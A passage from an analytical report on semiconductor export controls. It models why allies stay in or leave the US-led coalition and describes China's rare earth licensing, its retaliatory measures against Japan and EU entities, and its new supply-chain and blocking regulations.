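| Compensation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| American penalty | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total for staying** | **5** | **5** | **6** |
| Lost sales | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Retaliation | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 |
| Chinese reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
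| **Total for leaving** | **4.5** | **5.5** | **5.5** |
| Result | Stays by 0.5 | Leaves by 0.5 | Stays by 0.5 |

Nobody can measure these factors in common units, so adding them up cannot forecast what a particular government will do, but it does help show which factors each government can change. China directly controls the reward it offers and the damage it inflicts, and it can make retaliation look more or less likely. It can also increase the sales an ally loses by staying if it promises large orders for restricted machines. China's drive to replace foreign tools reduces those lost sales, because an ally gives up less by staying if Chinese factories no longer want its machines. But the security benefit would shrink too, since the controls would deny China less.

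In the starting case, China could push the ally out either by raising the reward from 0.5 to 1.5 or by raising the probability of retaliation from 0.4 to 0.6. If the ally leaves, China has to hand over a promised reward but has no reason to carry out a threat. Retaliating is a burden on China only when the ally stays, which may be one more reason why states threaten even if rewards are generally better at dividing coalitions.

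The United States controls the penalty and most of the compensation. It can also reduce lost sales by keeping the control list short, and its own conduct affects the security benefit. In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026), Sojun Park of MIT's Center for International Studies cites reports that the Trump administration disagreed internally about whether Nvidia should keep selling China the H20, an AI chip designed for that market. Park argues that this disagreement created doubt about how serious Washington was. An ally that gives up tool sales so that China cannot make AI chips gets less security benefit if American companies sell China the chips.

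### The weakest link

Even if most allies stay in the coalition, one supplier can undo the others' restraint by selling China what they withhold. If each member independently has a 90 per cent chance of staying, the chance that all stay is 73 per cent for three members (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 53 per cent for six. For six members to have a 90 per cent chance of all staying, each would need about a 98 per cent chance of staying.

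Some controls depend on fewer countries. Controls on immersion DUV machines require only the Netherlands and Japan to stay, which has an 81 per cent chance on the same assumption, and controls on EUV machines require only the Netherlands. A country's departure does not matter if it sells nothing that could replace a restricted item. If Japan dropped all its controls, China would still have no EUV machine. Britain contributes mainly chip designs and Canada exports little advanced technology, as Rogowsky notes, so China would gain few chipmaking tools if either left.

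Such a country could still become a route for smuggling. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that circumvention tends to happen in the gaps between national regimes. The United States has tried to close some of these gaps in countries that are not main suppliers. In October 2025 it signed trade agreements in which Malaysia and Cambodia promised to align with American controls and keep their companies from backfilling.

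The calculation assumes that members decide independently, but they do not. Several might leave for the same reason, such as a loss of confidence in Washington. If six members each had a 10 per cent chance of leaving and always left together, the coalition would have a 90 per cent chance of staying intact and a 10 per cent chance of losing all six. If no more than one could leave, the chance of losing a member would be 60 per cent.

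An ally's decision also depends on whether it expects the others to stay. If the ally in the starting case gets its security benefit of 3 only when two other suppliers also stay, it must be at least 83 per cent sure that both will. If it gives each a 90 per cent chance of staying, it is only 81 per cent sure of both, so it leaves. Doubt alone can therefore break up a coalition that every member would prefer to keep. The three governments did not publish their understanding of January 2023, so other suppliers could not know what they had promised and were left with this kind of doubt.

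A larger coalition has more members who might leave, but it may make each of them safer from retaliation. According to Rogowsky, Dutch officials worried that the Netherlands would be the only EU country openly targeting China, and they pressed for a European approach so that it would not face retaliation alone. If wider membership cut each country's chance of leaving from 10 to 5 per cent, a coalition of six would have a 74 per cent chance of keeping all its members, about the same as a coalition of three at 10 per cent.

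### What the toolmakers sell to China

Lost sales are the easiest factor to quantify. Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) and *ASML's China Sales Slump as Export Curbs Bite* (2026) report China's share of ASML's revenue. The Tokyo Electron figures are from AllMind's *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call* and Investing.com's *Tokyo Electron Q1 FY2026 slides*. EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026) covers the American toolmaker Lam Research. The figures are for different periods, so they can only be compared roughly.

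| Company | Period | China's share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | 2025 | 33% |
| ASML | October–December 2025 | 36% |
| ASML | January–March 2026 | 19% |
| Tokyo Electron | October–December 2024 | 42.7% |
| Tokyo Electron | January–March 2025 | 34.3% |
| Tokyo Electron | April–June 2025 | 38.6% |
| Lam Research | July–September 2025 | 43% |
| Lam Research | April–June 2026 | 26% |
| Lam Research | July–September 2026 | 35% |

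China's share of ASML's sales can fall simply because other customers buy more, so it is doubtful that the drop in early 2026 is a sign, as Caixin believes, that American controls are having a growing effect. ASML sold €32.7 billion of equipment and services in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*, and expects to sell €44–45 billion in 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). In October it repeated its forecast of a 20 per cent Chinese share, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) in *Global Times*. That would be about €9 billion. Chinese sales in 2025 were nearly €11 billion if China's 33 per cent share covers all sales, but closer to €8 billion if it covers machines alone, as ASML's quarterly regional figures usually do. ASML's Chinese business may therefore hardly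 have changed in euros.

Demand elsewhere has made China easier to replace as a customer. South Korea provided 45 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, largely because SK Hynix and Samsung were buying machines to make memory chips, according to Techzine's *ASML reports growth despite lower quarterly revenue*. ASML expects demand to exceed what it can supply in both 2027 and 2028. A company with more orders than it can fill loses little by turning one customer away if others want the same machines, but they do not always want them. Chinese factories mostly buy DUV machines, and in 2025 ASML sold more of these in China than it expected, while demand from makers of ordinary chips elsewhere stayed weak.

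Tokyo Electron is also doing well. In October 2026 it forecast an 87 per cent rise in operating profit, to 1.17 trillion yen, because of the AI boom, according to Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026). When Japan introduced its controls in 2023, the company had no such growth to offset lost Chinese sales. But this growth depends on AI spending, and Reuters also reports that investors are increasingly worried the spending will not pay off. If AI spending collapsed, the toolmakers would feel the loss of Chinese customers much more, and China could use the same offer to put more pressure on their governments.

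Lam's figures show that American companies have a lot at stake too. The company earned $2.89 billion in China in the September 2026 quarter. Lam said in a regulatory filing that American licensing rules had already reduced its Chinese revenue and increased its exposure to foreign competition. This is the standard American argument for making allies restrict sales as well. But a Dutch official could look at the same 35 per cent and ask why ASML should sell less.

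The "lost sales" in the sum are only those that the controls forbid, or would forbid under a proposed extension, minus what the company can sell to someone else. None of these shares measures that, because most of the sales they count are legal. The losses may also grow over time. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that tighter American rules would speed up China's development of competing machines, so that losing a sale today could mean losing the customer later. Dassen has an obvious interest in saying so, although replacing foreign tools is a stated goal in Chinese policy documents.

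### Where each country is exposed

Most of the Netherlands' exposure in this dispute comes from one company, ASML. This makes the Dutch loss easy to see and gives ASML unusual influence over the debate at home.

South Korean companies have both factories and customers in China. SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi accounts for roughly 40 per cent of the company's capacity for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, according to *The Alliance Tax* (2026), a China Focus student prize essay whose notes give a range of 30 to 40 per cent. Beijing could do the company great damage, because a plant cannot easily be moved, whereas an unsold machine can be redirected to another buyer. Washington could also do great damage. Rogowsky writes that BIS significantly hurt Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese operations when it revoked the waivers that let them bring in American equipment. Some of the harm the controls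 do to South Korea therefore comes from the United States, the coalition's leader.

Germany is in almost the opposite position from the Netherlands. The first American controls barely affected German companies, which mainly make mid-range chips and chemicals, so Germany's lost sales are small. But Germany sells China expensive machine tools and trades heavily with it overall, so Beijing could retaliate against industries unrelated to chips. France has a similar worry about aerospace parts, and Italy about luxury goods.

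Japan's toolmakers depend heavily on Chinese buyers, as Tokyo Electron's figures show. But Japan is also close to China and shares American concern about its military build-up, so it gains more security from the controls. Rogowsky describes a government that agrees with the purpose of the controls, wants a broad coalition so that Japanese companies do not suffer alone, and prefers to keep quiet about it. Park adds that the 2023 decision was controversial in Tokyo, where some policymakers and industry leaders feared angering China and losing Chinese customers.

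### Paying allies to stay

Park concludes that the United States must acknowledge these uneven costs and offset them if it wants the allies' controls to last. China Focus, which calls the costs an "alliance tax", makes a similar case and suggests that Washington offer industrial support, preference in government purchasing and shared technology. In *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that if Seoul joined the controls, better access to allied markets would gradually make up for lower exports to China. The delay is a problem because the exporters would lose the Chinese orders at once.

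Benefits that only members receive can also reduce free riding, because a country that keeps selling to China does not get them. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 partly took this approach. It gave 18 close partners access to advanced American chips without a licence, while most other countries would have needed one. The Trump administration dropped the rule later that year.

In the sum, compensation and the penalty are interchangeable. Washington could hold the ally in the third column just as well by raising the penalty from 2 to 3, and that would probably be cheaper. The argument for paying instead concerns the long term. China Focus predicts that a coalition built through economic pressure will eventually turn against the country that built it. This is plausible but unconfirmed. The Netherlands and Japan joined under American pressure in 2023, and both still had their controls in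 late 2026.

Paying allies for lost sales would give them a reason to exaggerate their losses, and a toolmaker that has replaced its Chinese orders with AI orders hardly needs the money. With ASML and Tokyo Electron doing so well, American funds seem better spent on helping allies deal with Chinese retaliation.

### Obstacles inside the G7

Rogowsky lists five obstacles to joint controls among the G7 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Italy, Britain and Canada). Two of them correspond closely to the security benefit and the lost sales that an ally weighs. Members disagree about how dangerous China's technological rise is, with Japan and Britain closer to the American view than the continental Europeans are, and some of their economies are more exposed than others. A third obstacle is choosing what to control. Including mid-range chips in a ban would increase both the security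 benefit and the lost sales, and governments often disagree about which level of performance matters to an army.

The other two obstacles affect governments that have already decided to stay. EU-wide controls need collective agreement, and Japan had to change its rules before it could act in 2023, so even willing governments take months to act. Enforcement is also uneven. Some European countries have historically pursued violations less vigorously than the United States, so a member can stay in the coalition and still let goods through.

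The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine suggests that the perceived threat and the trade at risk matter more than legal hurdles. Thirty-nine countries, including all the G7 members, South Korea and Taiwan, aligned their controls on Russia. Many of the same governments, with similar legal systems and officials, have moved much more slowly on China. Europeans saw Russia as a more immediate threat than China, and most of them had less trade to lose with Russia than with China.

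### Where the sum breaks down

The sum treats an ally as a single decision-maker, but its ministries have different priorities, and companies and regions lobby its government. The security benefit is spread across the whole population, while the losses may fall on a few firms that know what they are losing. If retaliation would hit an influential industry, ministers might count the damage at one and a half times its real size. The retaliation term in the starting case would then rise from 2 to 3 and the ally would leave, even though the country's actual gains and losses had not changed. China can exploit this by choosing targets with political influence.

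Canada's tariff dispute with China, which did not involve export controls, shows how a dispute over cars can hurt farmers, and how their losses can help to change a government's policy. In 2025 China put heavy tariffs on Canadian canola, an oilseed crop, after Canada had followed the United States in imposing a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars. In January 2026 Canada agreed to cut its tariff to 6.1 per cent for a limited number of cars, and China agreed to lower its tariff on canola seed from about 84 to 15 per cent. China Focus presents the deal as a sign that American demands are driving allies to hedge, but it was also an ordinary exchange of tariff cuts.

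The sum also treats the security benefit as fixed, although Chinese pressure can raise it. German officials became more wary after China punished Lithuania through trade in 2021, and in 2023 Germany published its first China strategy, which called China a systemic rival. Rogowsky judges that China's gallium and germanium licences strengthened the view in Washington, Tokyo and some European capitals that dependence on China was a liability. In the table's second column, the ally leaves because retaliation has become more likely. If the same threats also convinced its government that China was more dangerous, and this blowback raised the benefit from 3 to 4, the ally would stay. American penalties might have the opposite effect if they led an ally to see Washington as a threat to its independence and to value the coalition less.

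Finally, an ally can take a middle course between staying and leaving, called disalignment, by keeping its controls but quietly approving more licences. This recovers some of the lost sales and perhaps earns some Chinese goodwill, with little risk of an American penalty.

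## Chinese export licences as reward and punishment

China can use export licences to reward some countries and punish others. Chinese officials decide which foreign factories receive rare earths, a group of seventeen metals used in strong magnets, jet engines, missiles and some chipmaking equipment. They can approve one country's orders within weeks and delay another's for months without changing the published rules.

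China mined 61 per cent of the main rare earths in 2024 and refined 91 per cent, according to International Energy Agency estimates cited in S&P Global's *China bans rare earth exports to 14 European companies* (2026). Refining gives China more power than mining does, because magnet makers have little use for ore until the metals have been separated and purified.

### How a licence works

On 4 April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement extends to their oxides, alloys, compounds and mixtures, and to certain magnets. Zhou (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes the procedure for European buyers. For a German factory that uses dysprosium magnets, it goes roughly like this:

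1. The factory tells its Chinese supplier who will use the magnets and for what purpose, and provides technical specifications.
2. The supplier applies to China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM). The German factory cannot apply itself.
3. Officials examine the end user and the end use. They are supposed to decide within 45 days.
4. If they approve, the supplier can ship the magnets. Customs officers can detain any shipment that lacks a licence.

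European importers have complained about how much information the ministry requests. Some have been asked for product images and even photographs of production lines, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Any licensing office needs some of this information to keep materials away from weapons makers. But the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China warns that the applications let Beijing map the world's dependencies by company, product and component, according to The Star's *Brussels must resist ‘passive’ role in US-China trade war, EU chamber urges* (2026). Such a map would help officials work out which factories would stop first if China withheld a particular material.

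Delaying a licence can do much the same damage as refusing it. Suppose a factory has enough magnets for 60 days and its supplier applies for a licence to export more today. If the licence arrives after 45 days, there are two weeks left for shipping. If it arrives after 90 days, the factory stands idle for at least a month. Larger stocks would protect the factory, but they are hard to build up. In *China's multi-purpose export controls raise pressure on Europe to derisk*, written for the Berlin think tank MERICS in 2025, Arcesati and Gunter found that China seemed to approve enough for current production but not enough for stockpiling.

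The ministry's spokesperson said in October 2025 that export control "does not mean a ban on exports" and that officials would approve civilian applications that met the rules.

Officials can also make exporting easier by granting a general licence, which covers repeated shipments, instead of requiring a permit for each one. It can last up to three years, whereas the earlier rare earth licences lasted six months, according to Geopolitechs' *General License for Rare Earths and Critical Minerals*. The exporter needs an internal compliance system, a record of earlier exports and fairly stable customers. These conditions favour large, established traders, and a European company that wants to buy from a new supplier may find it harder to benefit.

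China also claims authority over some transactions entirely abroad. Its export control law covers foreign companies that re-export Chinese dual-use items or sell goods containing them. If the ministry bars a European arms maker from receiving such items, for example, a trader in Singapore is also forbidden to supply them. SIPRI notes that the United States was the only other country to apply its controls abroad in this way, and that China had strongly criticised it for doing so.

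### What set off each round

China introduced licences for gallium and germanium in July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its rule on lithography machines. The later measures had other triggers.

| Date | Chinese measure | Trigger | Who was hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | American tariffs | Buyers everywhere |
| October 2025 | Wider licensing, including some foreign-made goods | American Affiliates Rule (apparent) | Buyers everywhere, had it taken full effect |
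| January 2026 | Ban on dual-use exports for military purposes in Japan | Japanese remarks on Taiwan | Japan |
| April 2026 | Ban on dual-use exports to seven EU entities | Arms sales to Taiwan | European defence firms |
| July 2026 | Ban on dual-use exports to 14 EU entities | EU sanctions over Russia | Firms and institutes in eight EU countries |

The third column doesn't include any ally's chip controls, so it would be wrong to count all five measures as attempts to break up the chip coalition. The pressure could still affect how willing an ally is to keep its controls.

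### The rare earth licences of April 2025

China introduced the licences two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. They formally applied to exports to every country. American carmakers ran short of the licensed goods within weeks, which helped bring Trump to the negotiating table, according to analysts cited in *Under cover of trade truce with Trump, China expands economic pressure toolkit* (Chu, 2026). European carmakers and their suppliers also had to shut some production lines, although Europe had not imposed the tariffs.

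According to Arcesati and Gunter, Beijing then used the licences to seek a concession from Europe as well, pressing the EU before the EU-China summit of July 2025 to drop its extra tariffs on subsidised Chinese electric cars. The EU kept the tariffs. At the summit the two sides agreed on an improved procedure for rare earth exports, but in September the European Chamber complained that many companies, especially smaller ones, still faced serious disruption, as Fortune (2025) reported.

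China was offering relief in exchange for a concession on cars. The concession would not obviously have moved the EU away from Washington, since the United States also had high tariffs on Chinese electric cars. In the terms used earlier, the offer was hard bargaining rather than a wedge.

Defence companies had more trouble than carmakers. Arcesati and Gunter reported that access had improved for civilian manufacturers by the time they wrote, while Western arms makers still struggled to get licences. This is to be expected of an export control with a military purpose, and it also gives China some influence over how quickly Europe can rearm.

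### The October 2025 rules and the truce

On 9 October 2025 China announced much wider export controls. They covered five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), lithium battery materials, superhard materials such as industrial diamonds, and equipment for processing rare earths. China also required a Chinese licence for some products made abroad if they contained even traces of certain Chinese rare earths, and extended restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates.

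The licence requirement for foreign-made goods worked much like the American de minimis threshold, and the provision on affiliates worked much like the Affiliates Rule, which the United States had issued less than two weeks earlier. A Dutch or Japanese manufacturer with Chinese magnets in its machines and American chips in its control units could have needed permission from both China and the United States for a single sale.

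Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule. Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) describes the two suspensions as an exchange. *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms* (Lowenkron, 2025) reports that, according to the White House, China would also end its investigations of American companies in the semiconductor supply chain.

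The licensing requirements of April 2025 stayed in force. The truce removed the threat of a much wider system, but European companies buying dysprosium still had to go through the procedure described above.

The suspended rules did not take effect in November 2026. On 9 November the Commerce Ministry extended the pause by two months, to 10 January 2027, without giving further details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The American suspension of the Affiliates Rule runs out on the same day. Later in November China also extended to 27 January 2027 its suspension of a 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, but the ban on dual-use exports to the American military remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*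 (2026).

Short extensions maintain the threat, because companies cannot plan a new supply chain around a deadline two months away. The European Commission understood the suspension to cover the whole world, so European companies benefit from it too, but they depend on a bargain between Beijing and Washington in which the EU has no say.

### General licences for Americans first

The White House announced on 1 November 2025 that, as a further concession, China would issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, including gallium and germanium, so that American users and their foreign suppliers could buy them more easily. Washington called this the de facto removal of the April controls. Geopolitechs pointed out that China's own statement on the truce had not mentioned general licences.

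The EU did not think the promise included its industries. Two days later, the Commission's trade spokesman, Olof Gill, confirmed at a press conference that the April controls still applied to Europe and that talks with Beijing were continuing, according to *EU thinks it's been left out as China eases historic rare earth curbs* (Bermingham, 2025). Under the White House's wording, a German company that supplied an American carmaker might have qualified, while a competitor that supplied only Volkswagen would not.

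The gap did not last long. On 15 December the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that European companies had begun to report receiving general licences (Bloomberg, *China Starts Granting General Licenses for Rare Earths, EU Says*, 2025). Three days later MOFCOM (2025) confirmed that it had approved "a number of" applications, without saying how many or naming any countries. It said that some Chinese exporters now had enough experience to qualify. SIPRI mentions reports that China has applied its controls selectively since then.

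The United States, China's main rival, received the first public promise while the allies had to wait, which is the opposite of the order Crawford's theory would predict. The simplest explanation is that the United States had more to offer, since it could lower tariffs and suspend export rules. The episode may still have caused some ill feeling between the allies, because the Europeans had suffered from a dispute they did not start and then learned from a White House fact sheet that the United States would get relief. If so, Washington's way of negotiating contributed to the ill feeling as much as anything Beijing did.

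### The measures against Japan

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested in parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead to a Japanese military response. China, which claims Taiwan as its own territory, demanded that she retract the remark, but she refused.

On 6 January 2026 the Commerce Ministry banned all exports of dual-use items to Japanese military users, for military uses, or for any other use that would strengthen Japan's military capabilities. The ban took effect without a transition period, according to Crowell & Moring's *China Announces New Export Controls Targeting Japan* (2026). The last category is very broad, because a shipyard or an electronics company can contribute to military capabilities even if it sells mainly to civilians.

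On 24 February the ministry barred 20 Japanese entities, including a shipbuilding subsidiary of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, from receiving Chinese dual-use items. It put another 20, including the carmaker Subaru, on a watch list, saying it could not verify how they used such items. According to MOFCOM (2026), suppliers cannot use general licences for companies on the watch list. They must submit a risk assessment and a written promise that the goods will not help the Japanese military, and the normal time limit for a decision does not apply. Officials can therefore leave an application unanswered indefinitely. On 29 June the ministry added 20 more names to each list, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026).

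Chinese trade data for roughly the first five months of 2026 give some idea of the effect. The table draws on Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* and The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026).

| Material | Typical use | Chinese exports to Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium and terbium | Magnets for electric cars | None |
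| Unmixed yttrium and scandium | Aerospace | None |
| Molybdenum powder | Missile components | None |
| Some tungsten products | Cutting tools for car plants | None since January or February |
| Some gallium products | Semiconductors | None from January to April |
| Rare earth magnets | Electric motors | Down 35% in May from April |
| Germanium and graphite | Fibre optics, batteries | No significant change |
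| Light rare earths | Many, outside the licensing system | No major disruption |

The ministry says that the measures do not affect normal trade and that honest companies have nothing to fear. A military purpose could explain the figures for molybdenum and scandium, but less easily those for dysprosium and terbium. Japanese companies use the latter two metals in ordinary car motors, so a rule aimed at military users should have let some of those shipments through. China last exported either metal to Japan in October 2025, so exports seem to have stopped about two months before the ban.

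Beijing seems to have limited the pressure. The Straits Times judged that China had chosen measures that would hurt Japan without provoking a strong American reaction. It also judged them milder than the rare earth embargo of 2010, which followed an earlier dispute between China and Japan. Japanese companies used up stocks and turned to scrap. Mitsubishi Materials, a large tungsten processor, now gets about 70 per cent of its raw material from recycling.

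The measures were still in force at the beginning of December 2026. In November, twelve Japanese experts, including a former deputy head of the national security secretariat, warned that Japan might have to ration rare earths by company and industry if the measures continued, according to 유 (2026), *中 수출 규제 지속 땐 日 경제 비상사태*, in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo.

Takaichi's remarks explain why China has treated Japan differently from its neighbours. The February statement gives Japan's "remilitarization" as the reason and contains no demands about chipmaking tools, so the best reading is retaliation over Taiwan. According to SIPRI, some observers also see a warning to other countries about their position on Taiwan. This would be an attempt to keep allies out of a separate coalition that might help to defend the island.

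### The European companies on the control list

On 24 April 2026 China barred seven EU entities, including the Belgian gunmaker FN Herstal, from receiving Chinese dual-use items. MOFCOM (2026) gave arms sales to Taiwan or "collusion" with it as the reason, and said it had notified the EU beforehand. The day before the ban, the EU had announced a new round of sanctions over Russia's war in Ukraine that affected Chinese companies. The ban may therefore have been partly a response to those sanctions, even if the stated reason is true.

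The ministry was more open about its motive on 24 July, when it listed another 14 EU entities. The EU had put 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong on its own sanctions list the previous evening, and MOFCOM (2026) called its decision a response to these "egregious acts". The entities it listed included the German arms company Rheinmetall, the Czech vehicle maker Tatra Trucks, and two Polish institutions, Vigo Photonics and Wrocław University of Science and Technology. Others were from Italy, France, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Bulgaria. Chinese exporters can still ask for permission in special circumstances, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*.

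*China hits Europe's defence industry in response to the EU's 21st sanctions* (2026), by the Warsaw research institute OSW, calls the speed and intensity of China's July response unprecedented. Earlier responses had been much smaller, such as restrictions on two Lithuanian banks. OSW also believes Beijing wanted to weaken support for new EU measures against Chinese industrial competition and deepen divisions among the member states. It cites as a precedent how China discouraged Germany from backing the tariffs on electric cars.

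The division OSW describes is plausible, but China's list is weak evidence for it. China responded to 14 names with 14 of its own, spread over eight countries, which gives those countries a shared grievance. A list designed to divide would have spared the members Beijing hoped to win over and hit the others harder. OSW's better evidence is the private pressure on individual governments, because China can tailor its offers and threats to each one.

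### Penalties for leaving China or obeying foreign controls

Two Chinese regulations of April 2026 concern the companies that have to carry out foreign controls. Both took effect on the day of publication.

The first, of 7 April, covers the security of industrial and supply chains. Article 15 lets the authorities investigate a foreign company that violates "normal market transaction principles", interrupts normal business with Chinese partners or discriminates against them. They can then restrict its trade with China, its investment there and its dealings with Chinese companies. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) explains that Article 15 could apply to a company that refuses a sale because its own government's export controls forbid it. People in China must carry out the penalties, and the authorities can bar anyone who fails to do so from leaving the country.

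Lawyers disagree about how much harm a company must have done before China can investigate it. Debevoise reads Article 15 as setting out two separate grounds, discrimination against Chinese companies and substantial damage to China's supply chains. The English translation in Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* seems to connect the two, so that discrimination counts only if it causes or threatens substantial harm. One cancelled order might be enough for an investigation on the first reading, but probably not on the second.

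A company that only wants a second supplier may also be at risk. Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, does not rule out that officials could treat moving a production line from China to Southeast Asia as an interruption of normal transactions. The same regulation encourages enterprises to explore "diversified supply channels". Michael Hart, president of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, told Reuters that China can cut its purchases from foreign firms with little consequence, while a foreign firm that cuts its dependence on China risks an investigation.

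The other regulation, of 13 April, is directed at foreign laws that reach into China's business from outside. It works in stages:

1. The Ministry of Justice decides that a foreign measure is "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction".
2. From then on, nobody may carry out the measure or help to do so. Chinese citizens and organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, can ask for an exemption.
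3. A foreign company that carries out or promotes the measure can end up on a Malicious Entity List. The penalties include visa bans, frozen assets, fines and a ban on trade with China.
4. A Chinese company that suffers a loss can sue.

If the Dutch government refuses ASML a licence to export a lithography machine, ASML is obeying the law of its own country, and it would be odd to call that extraterritorial. The term fits much better if an American rule forbids the same sale. The April 13 regulation may therefore give allies another reason to control exports under their own laws. Doing so would not make them safe, because the supply chain regulation can apply whichever government forbade the sale.

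China had not made clear how strictly it would enforce either regulation. Debevoise noted in April 2026 that the authorities had used similar powers fairly rarely. That may be changing. SIPRI counts more than 50 additions to the Unreliable Entity List, an older Chinese blacklist, in 2025, up from four in 2024. In June 2026 the Commerce Ministry also encouraged people to report exporters who evade the mineral controls, for example by taking products apart or sending them through a third country.

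### What the licences did to trade and factories

Chinese exports of rare earths and magnets fell sharply after April 2025 and had not recovered by July 2026, according to S&P Global. It assessed dysprosium oxide delivered to North America at $2,100 a kilogram in June 2026, unchanged from May, and terbium oxide at $4,800, up from $4,700. Prices had largely stopped rising by then, but that does little to help a company that cannot get a licence.

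The most detailed figures on delays come from the European Chamber, which reported in September 2025 that only 19 of 141 licence applications had succeeded, or about 13 per cent, according to Table.Media's *Survey* (2025). These seem to be applications that members had brought to the Chamber. Companies are more likely to ask for help when something has gone wrong, so the approval rate for all European buyers was probably higher.

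A broader survey of about 130 companies followed on 1 December 2025. Porylo's *China Export Controls Concerning* reports that 40 per cent found that approval took longer than the official 45 days, and 40 per cent said the controls had added more than two months to deliveries. Bluewin's *Trade Survey* reports that 68 per cent said their factories outside China needed Chinese parts or materials. Companies with licensing problems had more reason to answer, so the survey has the same weakness as the earlier count, though to a lesser degree.

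General licences helped only somewhat. The European Chamber (2026) found in April that the process had improved marginally over the previous year and could still take several months. Zhou mentions a "green channel" for exports to the EU but advises companies to plan on the normal waiting time until its effect is clear.

The United States also had serious supply problems, which for much of 2025 may have been worse than the allies'. American officials and companies told Reuters that they needed Chinese yttrium to make jet engines, and the shortage complicated a deal in which China would buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of Boeing aircraft.

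### Weaker controls or closer allies

There is little evidence that the licences weakened the allies' chip controls. Japan and the Netherlands kept theirs, and nothing in the public record shows that either government quietly approved more sales to calm Beijing.

Washington gave way more visibly. It loosened restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 and suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of the truce. Arcesati and Gunter contrast the H20 decision with the EU's refusal to drop its car tariffs. Geopolitechs argues that China could present the suspension as proof that American export controls are negotiable. These concessions may matter more for the coalition than any pressure on Tokyo or The Hague. The allies have less reason to give up sales for a common policy if the coalition's leader trades parts of that policy for minerals.

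The sanctions on Russia offer a more direct test of whether punishment deters, because the EU had to decide on sanctions again after China retaliated. China listed seven European entities in April 2026, a day after one round of EU sanctions, and the EU listed 14 Chinese and Hong Kong companies in July. If the April measure was partly a warning about Russia, it did not prevent the July listings, though the EU might have gone further without it.

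Japan's case is less settled. Takaichi had not retracted the remarks, and Tokyo joined a G7 pledge to rely on no single country for more than 60 per cent of their rare earths by 2030, so China's pressure seems to have backfired. But Japanese business is pushing the other way. Masayoshi Matsumoto, the chairman of Sumitomo Electric, a major tungsten buyer, said in June that Japan would have to talk to China if the situation continued. In October the Financial Times reported that Japan, fearing a shortage of yttrium, had asked Washington to help persuade China to ease the restrictions. China replied, in Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026), that the controls were lawful and that its position had not changed.

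That request tests whether the United States can protect Japan. In November the United States obtained two more months of relief for itself, but at the start of December the restrictions on Japan remained in place. If this continues, some in Tokyo may conclude that the alliance brings them Chinese pressure and too little American help. Others will conclude that Japan needs the alliance more than ever, since China has shown what it is prepared to do.

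Companies have responded by looking for other suppliers, though so far they mostly have plans. In the Chamber's survey, 32 per cent of respondents planned to buy the affected goods elsewhere and 36 per cent to develop supply capacity outside China, according to Daily Sabah's *EU firms look for new suppliers amid China's export checks*. Jens Eskelund, the Chamber's president, spoke in April 2026 of a "profound mindset change" and expected a measurable economic effect at some point, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU firms rethink China ops over rare earths curbs* (2026).

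These plans may be hard to carry out. A new refinery needs a large investment, and Arcesati and Gunter point out that China could make it unprofitable by relaxing its licences for a while and letting cheap Chinese metal back onto the market. A general licence can have this effect even if Beijing grants it in good faith, because a buyer with three years of secure supply has less reason to pay more for metal from elsewhere. Japan began to reduce its dependence after the 2010 embargo, with substantial government support, but sixteen years later its experts are discussing how to ration its remaining supply.

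## The Nexperia dispute

In October 2025 China cut off exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, and carmakers soon ran short of parts. Days earlier, an American rule had extended trade restrictions to Nexperia because of its Chinese owner, and the Dutch government had put the company under emergency supervision. China's measure targeted a single company, unlike its licensing rules for mineral exports that year, which applied to buyers everywhere.

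### A Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner

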